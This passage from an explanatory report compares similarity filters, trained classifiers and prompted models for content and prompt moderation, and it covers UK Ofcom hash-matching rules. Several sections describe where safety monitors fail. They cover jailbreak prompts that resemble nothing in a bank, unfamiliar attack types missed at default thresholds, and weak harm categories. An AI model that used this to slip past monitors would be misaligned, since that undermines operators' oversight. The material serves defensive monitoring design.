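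A likely reason is that cosine similarity counts every number in the embedding equally, whatever the task, while a trained classifier can give more weight to the directions that distinguish harmful intent from a sensitive topic. The classifier needs enough labels to learn those directions, and this training set had 13,000 harmful prompts. It may not outperform the similarity filter on a harm with only three known examples.

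Ahmed and colleagues also found that the boosted trees missed all 60 prompts of one unfamiliar attack type at the default threshold. A much lower threshold caught all 60, but an operator who hadn't seen the attack would have had no reason to choose it.

The differences the paper reports between methods are more useful than its absolute rates, which need caution. At a threshold of 0.25, precision was 95.2%, so about one flag in 20 was false. But the paper also reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.03, so the two results can't describe the same prompts.

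Nearest-neighbour search is slower than a trained classifier, but the difference matters little. Computing the embedding took 35 milliseconds for every method, and at the exact-search speeds Loh and Lee measured, searching 26,000 vectors of this length would add only about one millisecond.

### Searching a language model's activations

A filter can also store activations instead of embeddings. kNNGuard's recommended bank has 50 prompts the operator wants to allow and 50 it wants to reject. An unmodified language model processes each, and the filter keeps the activations from several of its layers. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest stored prompts in each layer and calculates

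$$s=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

where d_i is the cosine distance to neighbour i, and y_i is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one. It then averages over the layers, giving more weight to those that separate the two groups better. It also computes a score from ordinary sentence embeddings and relies more on whichever score is farther from 0.5.

Weighting each neighbour's vote by 1/distance gives a single close match to a rejected prompt more influence than it would have in a plain vote. If one of 13 neighbours is a rejected prompt at distance 0.1 and the other 12 are allowed prompts at distance 0.5, the score is 10/(10 + 24), or 0.29, and the new prompt would probably pass. If the rejected prompt were at distance 0.02, the score would rise to 0.68.

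Mindgard reports that kNNGuard had an average F1 of 87.4% over six test areas, compared with 82.7% for the best fine-tuned topic filter and 79.2% for a fine-tuned safety model. kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds per prompt, while the topic filter took 126 and the safety model took 455.

The averages aren't directly comparable. kNNGuard's average includes three areas where the task was to recognise the permitted subject, such as medicine, and it scored between 95.3% and 99.3% on those. Its overall average was 87.4%, so it must have averaged about 77% on the three security areas. The safety model's 79.2% comes only from safety tests, so kNNGuard may have no advantage on safety. Its speed and small bank are better supported than the claim of higher accuracy.

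Long prompts are a problem for this method too. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tested it on harmful and harmless content with a bank of short examples. The activation score's AUROC fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55, close to guessing, on prompts of over 1,000 tokens. The embedding score's AUROC on the long prompts was higher, at 0.79. Activations shift as a prompt gets longer, so a long prompt is far from every short example, whatever its subject. Using a separate bank for long prompts raised the whole system's AUROC on them from 0.72 to 0.89.

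Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, compared activations with the centres of harmful and harmless examples. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less in directions where the data naturally vary a lot:

$$d(h,\mu)^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here h is the prompt's activation vector, μ is a centre, and Σ is a matrix that records how the examples vary. If μ₁ is the harmful centre and μ₀ the harmless one, subtracting the two squared distances gives

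$$d(h,\mu_0)^2-d(h,\mu_1)^2=2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

This is positive when h is closer to the harmful centre. The right-hand side has the form w·h + b, so within one layer the method draws a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. In this case, comparing an input with stored centres is therefore nearly the same as running a trained classifier.

The method was tested in four versions, each using activations from a different language model, and their average F1 on eight datasets ranged from 86.0% to 90.2%. Only one version beat the best of five fine-tuned safety models, which scored 88.9%, but all four beat the other safety models. The method was already competitive when trained on 1,000 examples, and it added less than 0.001% to the computing needed to process the prompt.

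With activations from a Llama model, ordinary distance in the last layer gave an average F1 of 77.2%. The Mahalanobis distance raised this to 86.3%, and adding more layers raised it to 88.3%. The choice of distance can therefore matter more than whether a filter stores examples or trains a classifier, but the Mahalanobis distance needs a reasonable number of examples to estimate its covariance matrix well.

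### Stored cases as precedents

A monitor can use similarity search to find relevant past decisions rather than to make the decision itself. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, the five human-labelled posts most similar to the one being judged. Both models read text as a language model does but return a probability or a choice from a list instead of free text. The table shows their AUROC with and without the labelled posts.

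| Dataset | Jev alone | Jev with precedents | Laya alone | Laya with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, offensive tweets | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain, offensive posts | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| ModerationBench, Bluesky posts | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |

Precedents helped Jev on all three datasets, though only slightly on HateXplain. They helped Laya on ModerationBench but made it clearly worse on the other two, where it labeled many more posts offensive without getting better at distinguishing offensive posts from the rest. Operators therefore can't assume that showing a model similar cases will improve its performance.

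Precedents made the biggest difference when the models had to choose among 41 written rules from Facebook's hate-speech policy. Jev gave the same answer as the human annotators for 29.4% of sentences with the rules alone, and for 51.6% when it also had precedents. Written rules leave room for interpretation, and past decisions show how people have applied them.

These gains came from collections with many labelled examples. The search for hate-speech precedents used about 3,200 sentences, from a training set with examples of all 41 rules. For a truly rare harm, the search would still return five posts, but they might all be irrelevant or harmless. A monitor that relies on them could do worse than one that uses only the input.

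### Weak categories

Classifiers also miss some harms far more often than others. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, ran three moderation systems on 1,500 AI-generated images that people had labelled. This is their recall at a threshold of 0.5:

| Category | ShieldGemma (Google) | OpenAI | Rekognition (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
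| Violence | 37.2% | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Sexual content | 20.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.5% | 14.9% | 64.9% |
| Hate speech | 56.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 31.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's 14.9% recall on self-harm corresponds to 14 of 94 images, with a 95% interval of 7% to 22%. But its AUROC for self-harm was 0.95, so it usually scored these images higher than the others, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. Rekognition and ShieldGemma caught far more of the self-harm images, but over 80% of their self-harm flags were false.

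OpenAI's system had an AUROC of 0.49 on hate speech and 0.47 on stereotypes, no better than guessing, so changing the threshold wouldn't fix these results. Neither OpenAI's system nor ShieldGemma has a category for these harms in images, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the highest score in any category. A missing category is much like a missing entry in an embedding filter's bank, since the system has nothing to connect the input with. Stereotypes are also hard for people to judge, and the annotators sometimes disagreed.

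The study tested only AI-generated images, which may be harder for systems trained mostly on photographs. It didn't include a similarity filter, so it can't show whether comparing images with stored examples would have worked better in the weak categories.

### Explaining and comparing decisions

A similarity filter can show a reviewer the stored example that triggered a flag. This makes errors easy to trace, and the operator can delete the example if it is vague or mislabelled. But the match doesn't show which feature the flagged text shares with the example. Logistic regression and probes give a score, which is less helpful to someone who wants to appeal a flag.

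A monitor with a written policy can identify the rule that an input breaks, but it may identify the wrong rule even when it correctly flags the input. On the Facebook rules, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev, with both rules and precedents, flagged 96.5% of the sentences that broke a rule but identified the correct rule for only 54.3%.

In the table, "trained classifier" covers small classifiers on embeddings, fine-tuned safety models and probes.

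| | Similarity filter | Trained classifier | Language model with a written policy | Fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harm that many people repeat | 96–100% recall on three TikTok trends | Under 3% before retraining | Can apply a new rule at once | No, because TikTok's classifier had no examples |
| Isolated cases | Misses them unless a stored example is close | Catches some that share features with known harms | May catch those that the policy describes | None |
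| Harms with thousands of labels | 86.0% recall at 96.3% precision | 95.9% recall at 95.2% precision | Not tested | Partly; Ahmed and colleagues used the same embeddings but not the same false positive rate |
| Cost per input | One embedding and a search | Almost nothing for a probe, more for a fine-tuned model | Usually the highest | Only for probes and language models, by Kramár and colleagues |
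| Explanation | The matching example | Usually just a score | A rule, which may be the wrong one | None |
| Speed of update | Seconds to a day | Hours to days | As long as it takes to edit and test the policy | Partly; the published times leave out some of the work |

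## How should similarity filters and classifiers be combined?

An operator can run a similarity filter and a classifier side by side and let either one flag an input, or run the filter first and send only the inputs it selects to the classifier. The first arrangement catches more harmful inputs, while the second uses less compute and raises fewer false alarms but misses any harmful input that the filter doesn't select.

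### Letting either one flag

If the filter has recall r₁, the classifier has recall r₂ and their misses are independent, the pair's recall is

$$R=1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

With recalls of 0.7 and 0.8, both miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of harmful inputs, so the pair catches 94%. But if the classifier already catches everything that the filter does, the pair catches only 80%. Both results fit a more general formula,

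$$R=r_2+(1-r_2)\,u$$

where u is the share of the classifier's misses that the filter catches. It is 0.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. An operator who already has a classifier should therefore test the filter on harmful inputs that the classifier missed, since the filter's overall recall says little about what it would add.

Similarity filters and classifiers rarely miss harmful inputs independently, because unusual inputs are hard for both. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 harmful inputs are common kinds, 100 are rare, and the misses are independent within each group.

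| | Common kinds | Rare kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Classifier | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Either | 96% | 51% | 92% |

Together, the two monitors have an overall recall of 92% instead of 94%, and they still miss about half of the rare cases. But they catch far more of those cases than either monitor alone, which is the best argument for the added expense of running both.

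Adding the filter can also increase false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs, the pair flags between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how much their errors overlap. The operator could instead accept the same increase from a looser classifier threshold. Suppose that loosening the threshold until the classifier flags 1% of harmless inputs would raise its recall from 0.80 to 0.84. If the pair also flags 1%, adding the filter is the better choice only when u is above 0.2.

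### Letting the filter choose what the classifier sees

In a staged arrangement, the system catches a harmful input only if the filter passes it to the classifier and the classifier flags it. If the filter's recall is 0.7 and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful inputs it receives, the combined recall is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and even a perfect classifier would raise it only to 0.7.

Operators accept this because of the savings. If the filter costs c₁ per input, the classifier costs c₂, and the filter sends on a share q of inputs, the average cost is

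$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 100 and q = 0.5%, the average per input is 1.5 instead of 100. If the classifier rejects nine in ten of the filter's false alarms, a 0.5% false positive rate also falls to 0.05%.

A filter in this position doesn't need a strict threshold, since a false alarm only triggers one run of the classifier. How loose the threshold can be depends on the harmless traffic. The next table combines the English results that Alanova and colleagues reported for their bank of jailbreak prompts with a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the attacks it receives.

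| Test set and threshold | Attacks sent on | Harmless prompts sent on | Attacks caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the bank, 0.79 | 27% | 1.3% | 24% |
| Same source as the bank, 0.725 | 78% | 28% | 70% |
| Aegis 2.0, about 0.62 | 50% | 29% | 45% |

On Aegis, the classifier would have to process 29% of the harmless prompts, and the filter and classifier together would still miss more than half of the attacks. Comparing prompts with a bank of known attacks is therefore a poor way to choose which ones to send to a general safety classifier.

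Sending the classifier a random sample of the remaining inputs removes the absolute limit on what it can find, but it barely changes recall. If the filter has a recall of 0.7 and the classifier also gets 1% of everything else, the pair's recall rises from 0.630 to 0.633. The sample is more useful for discovering new kinds of harm. If people send n variants of an attack that the filter doesn't recognise, the chance that at least one reaches the classifier is

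$$1-0.99^n$$

This is 63% for 100 variants and 95% for 300, but only 1% for an attack that someone sends once.

A better first stage sends an input on if either the similarity filter or a small trained classifier flags it. The small classifier can run on the embedding the filter has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. If the two have recalls of 0.7 and 0.8 and their misses are independent, the second-stage classifier receives 94% of harmful inputs and the whole system catches about 85%. The real figure would probably be lower because both depend on the same embedding.

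The operator can also send the second stage any inputs that are unusually far from everything stored. Sangfor's production system already sets such conversations aside to look for gaps in its training data. Sending them on reverses the usual rule, which lets unfamiliar inputs pass, and is one of the few ways to focus on rare cases that take few resources. It works only if there are few enough unfamiliar harmless inputs for the second stage to handle.

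### Cascades in use

Published systems mostly put a small classifier first. In Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers, small classifiers screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first stage can flag exchanges fairly freely because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the system used a fortieth as much compute as their baseline, a single large classifier that read every exchange. OpenAI also runs smaller classifiers before its Safety Reasoner. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave very good accuracy with little compute.

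ActiveFence's SPIRE is closer to the staged filter described above. It passes only borderline matches to its slower model, so an attack that resembles nothing in the bank never reaches that model.

TikTok uses its similarity filter alongside its classifier. The classifier added little on new trends, but it covers the many ordinary violations for which nobody has set up a trend. None of these companies has published its system's recall on isolated cases in real traffic, so it's unclear which arrangement is best for such cases.

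### Feeding new cases back into the bank

The two kinds of monitor can also help each other over time. A classifier can find a harmful input that the bank doesn't cover, and the bank can then catch copies that the classifier would miss. The cycle goes like this:

1. A classifier, a reviewer or a user report brings up a possible new case.
2. A person confirms that it is harmful.
3. The operator compares its embedding with a sample of harmless traffic to see how many false alarms it would cause.
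4. The example enters the bank, and the filter starts to catch near copies.
5. Reviewers check the first matches, and the operator deletes the entry if it was a mistake.
6. When enough confirmed examples have accumulated, the operator retrains the classifier on them.

Suppose people upload 1,000 copies of a new harmful video at a rate of 20 an hour, and the classifier catches 2% of them. It will catch its first copy after about 50 uploads, or two and a half hours. If review and testing take another two hours, 40 more copies arrive in the meantime. A filter with 95% recall then misses about 45 of the remaining 910. Roughly 135 copies get through, compared with 980 for the classifier alone.

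The calculation overstates the chance that the classifier will start the cycle, because a classifier that misses one copy will probably miss most of the others too. A user report may have to start it instead. The cycle does much less for rare harms. If there are only five copies, the classifier has about a 10% chance of catching at least one, and if there is only one copy, adding it to the bank comes too late to help.

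A source other than the filter should confirm each new entry, because the bank can drift if the filter adds its own matches automatically. At a threshold of 0.85, an input can match a stored example up to 32 degrees away. Once added, that input can match another up to 32 degrees farther on, whose similarity to the original example may be only 0.45. After a few more additions like this, the bank could contain harmless examples.

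Deleting an entry takes effect at once, which is an advantage over a classifier trained on a wrong label. However, one false alarm doesn't prove that an entry is wrong. The stored example may be harmful and the new input merely similar, in which case deleting the entry would lose a real case. The operator should check the original example, if it's available, before deleting the entry.

If all the new training examples come from inputs that the system flagged, retraining teaches the classifier more about harms it already catches and nothing about those it misses. Adding cases from user reports and random samples helps correct this. The operator should also remove near copies before retraining, or a single video with thousands of copies could dominate the training data. Once the new classifier reliably catches variants of a common harm, the operator can remove some of the matching entries from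 the bank. A lone example of a rare harm should usually stay, since one extra example is unlikely to have changed the classifier much.

### British rules on known intimate images

Britain is writing parts of this process into its online-safety rules. Ofcom issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023, and the UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, describes the measures in them as recommended steps that providers can take to comply with their legal duties. Ofcom's first codes already expected high-risk providers, including smaller file-hosting services, to use hash matching for known child sexual abuse images. By January 2026, Ofcom had reported that some file-sharing services adopted perceptual hash matching after the regulator began enforcement action.

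On 18 May 2026 Ofcom announced that it would extend hash matching to intimate images shared without consent. The exact terms are in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). The measure covers services where users can share photographs, videos or other images, if they fall into one of these groups:

- services at high risk of intimate image abuse that mainly host pornography, have more than 700,000 monthly active users in the UK, or store or share files
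- large services at medium or high risk of it

The measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly. Services must check existing content within a reasonable time, and check new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. A parallel measure covers search services.

The government laid the draft before Parliament on 1 June, and either House had 40 days to reject it. If neither did, Ofcom could issue the amendment, which would come into force 21 days later. Ofcom expected this in autumn 2026. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government described the measure as a clear legal expectation that services use perceptual hash matching "or demonstrably equivalent tools". That wording might allow copy-detection embeddings, but the draft itself names only perceptual and cryptographic hashes. Cryptographic hashes, which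 match only identical files, are for cases where the available hashes don't allow perceptual matching of video.

Hash matching suits non-consensual intimate images because a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, but that person can supply the information. With StopNCII.org, the database that Ofcom treats as the standard to equal or beat, people create a hash on their own device without uploading the image. The database's staff therefore can't confirm what the image shows, and a malicious user could submit the hash of a news photograph.

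The draft deals with this by distinguishing verified hashes, which someone determined to be of intimate image abuse at the time of upload, from unverified ones. When content first matches an unverified hash, the service must treat it as suspect and review it. The service must also review the first match after any change to its perceptual matching settings. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the results. This is a cascade in which the expensive second stage, review, is needed mainly for new entries.

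Services must also take reasonable steps to add hashes of abuse they discover and remove hashes that turn out to be wrong. If a moderator finds that a perceptual match is harmless, that is grounds for removing the stored hash only if the service reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical, because a merely similar hash could belong to a different picture. The service can also remove a hash if it reasonably believes, from viewing the original image or otherwise, that the original isn't abusive.

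A service must strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account its level of risk, the share of its matches that are false and how well it can identify false matches. There is no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. The service must review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasoning. The set of hashes must cover "a significant number" of original items, but there is no figure for this either.

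Under Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), services should usually review a larger proportion of matches if they favour recall over precision or use unverified hashes, unless another technology verifies the content. They can review fewer when confidence is high and waiting for a reviewer would leave an abusive image online. They should also review some content that the filter didn't flag, including content from user reports and stratified samples.

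The guidance defines a false negative as illegal content that the technology "was intended to detect under its current configuration". This appears to exclude abusive images that nobody has hashed. A service could therefore report high recall even if it missed most of the intimate image abuse on its platform.

Survivors have raised the same problem. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner named Zoe points out that the measure doesn't help women who were drugged and raped and don't know whether images exist. Some now search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom says victims would need to report an image only once, through a service such as StopNCII.org. This helps someone who has had to report the same picture repeatedly, but not someone who has no image to report.

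### Child abuse images that nobody has seen before

Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom's decisions of 16 November 2026 would require large platforms to use tools that detect child sexual abuse material even when nobody has seen or hashed it before. The duty covers only content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

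The use of hash matching is also expanding. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), a press release from the British culture department (DCMS), announced that pornography sites will have to match uploads against known child abuse images, and that other platforms will have to use hash matching for terrorist material. The government planned to lay the measures before Parliament the same day.

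The duties on known and unseen images only make sense if platforms run hash matching and classifiers in parallel. If a platform used hash matching to select images for its classifier, the classifier would receive almost nothing new. When a classifier flags a new abuse image and a reviewer confirms it, the platform can add a hash of the image to a shared database, so that platforms without a good classifier can block copies.

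False alarms are a greater concern for unseen images, because the platform has no stored original to check them against. Suppose a platform receives 10 million public images a day, 10 of them new abuse images, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It will flag 8 real cases and about 1,000 harmless images, a precision below 1%. Under the November rules, platforms must permanently ban adults they discover sharing child abuse material, with exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. A flag with such low precision may justify a quick human review but not a ban.

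In December 2025, before the final decision, Ofcom (2025) wrote that services should adopt automated detection of new material where it is "accurate and effective". Numerical accuracy requirements fit better under a separate power. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom issue a technology notice ordering a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The software must first meet accuracy standards set by the government. Martin reports that those standards came into force in September 2026 and that Ofcom hadn't announced any accredited tool by mid-November. The standards apply to technology notices, so a platform that follows the code doesn't automatically have to meet them.

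In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) criticised the proposals during Ofcom's consultation. One part asked larger platforms to assess detection technology against qualitative criteria and adopt it if suitable. Smith questioned whether this was clear and certain enough for human rights law, which protects users' freedom of expression. He also contrasted the British approach with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which prohibits general monitoring obligations.

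The same article, republished by SCL as *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, adds that automated tools lack context from outside the platform, which can determine whether a post is criminal. It also says that tuning a tool to catch more usually produces more false positives. Missing context matters most for fraud and grooming, where the same words can be innocent or criminal. It matters less for child abuse images, because what makes them illegal is usually visible in the picture.

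Ofcom's final decision partly reflects that difference. It dropped the plan for automatic fraud detection, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. It will consult on other harms in 2027. For intimate images, it relies on the reviews, written records, procedures for removing wrong hashes, and users' rights to complain and appeal to address the risk of false matches. These safeguards should limit the damage from individual errors, but they don't fully answer the complaint about vagueness, since two services could accept very different error rates and both call their balance appropriate.

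The main concession to privacy is that the rules cover only public content. Campaigners wanted Ofcom to require scanning on people's devices, before encryption, but it replied that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices. The rules also don't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, although high cost alone doesn't exempt one. Platforms can judge an encrypted group chat as a whole by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".
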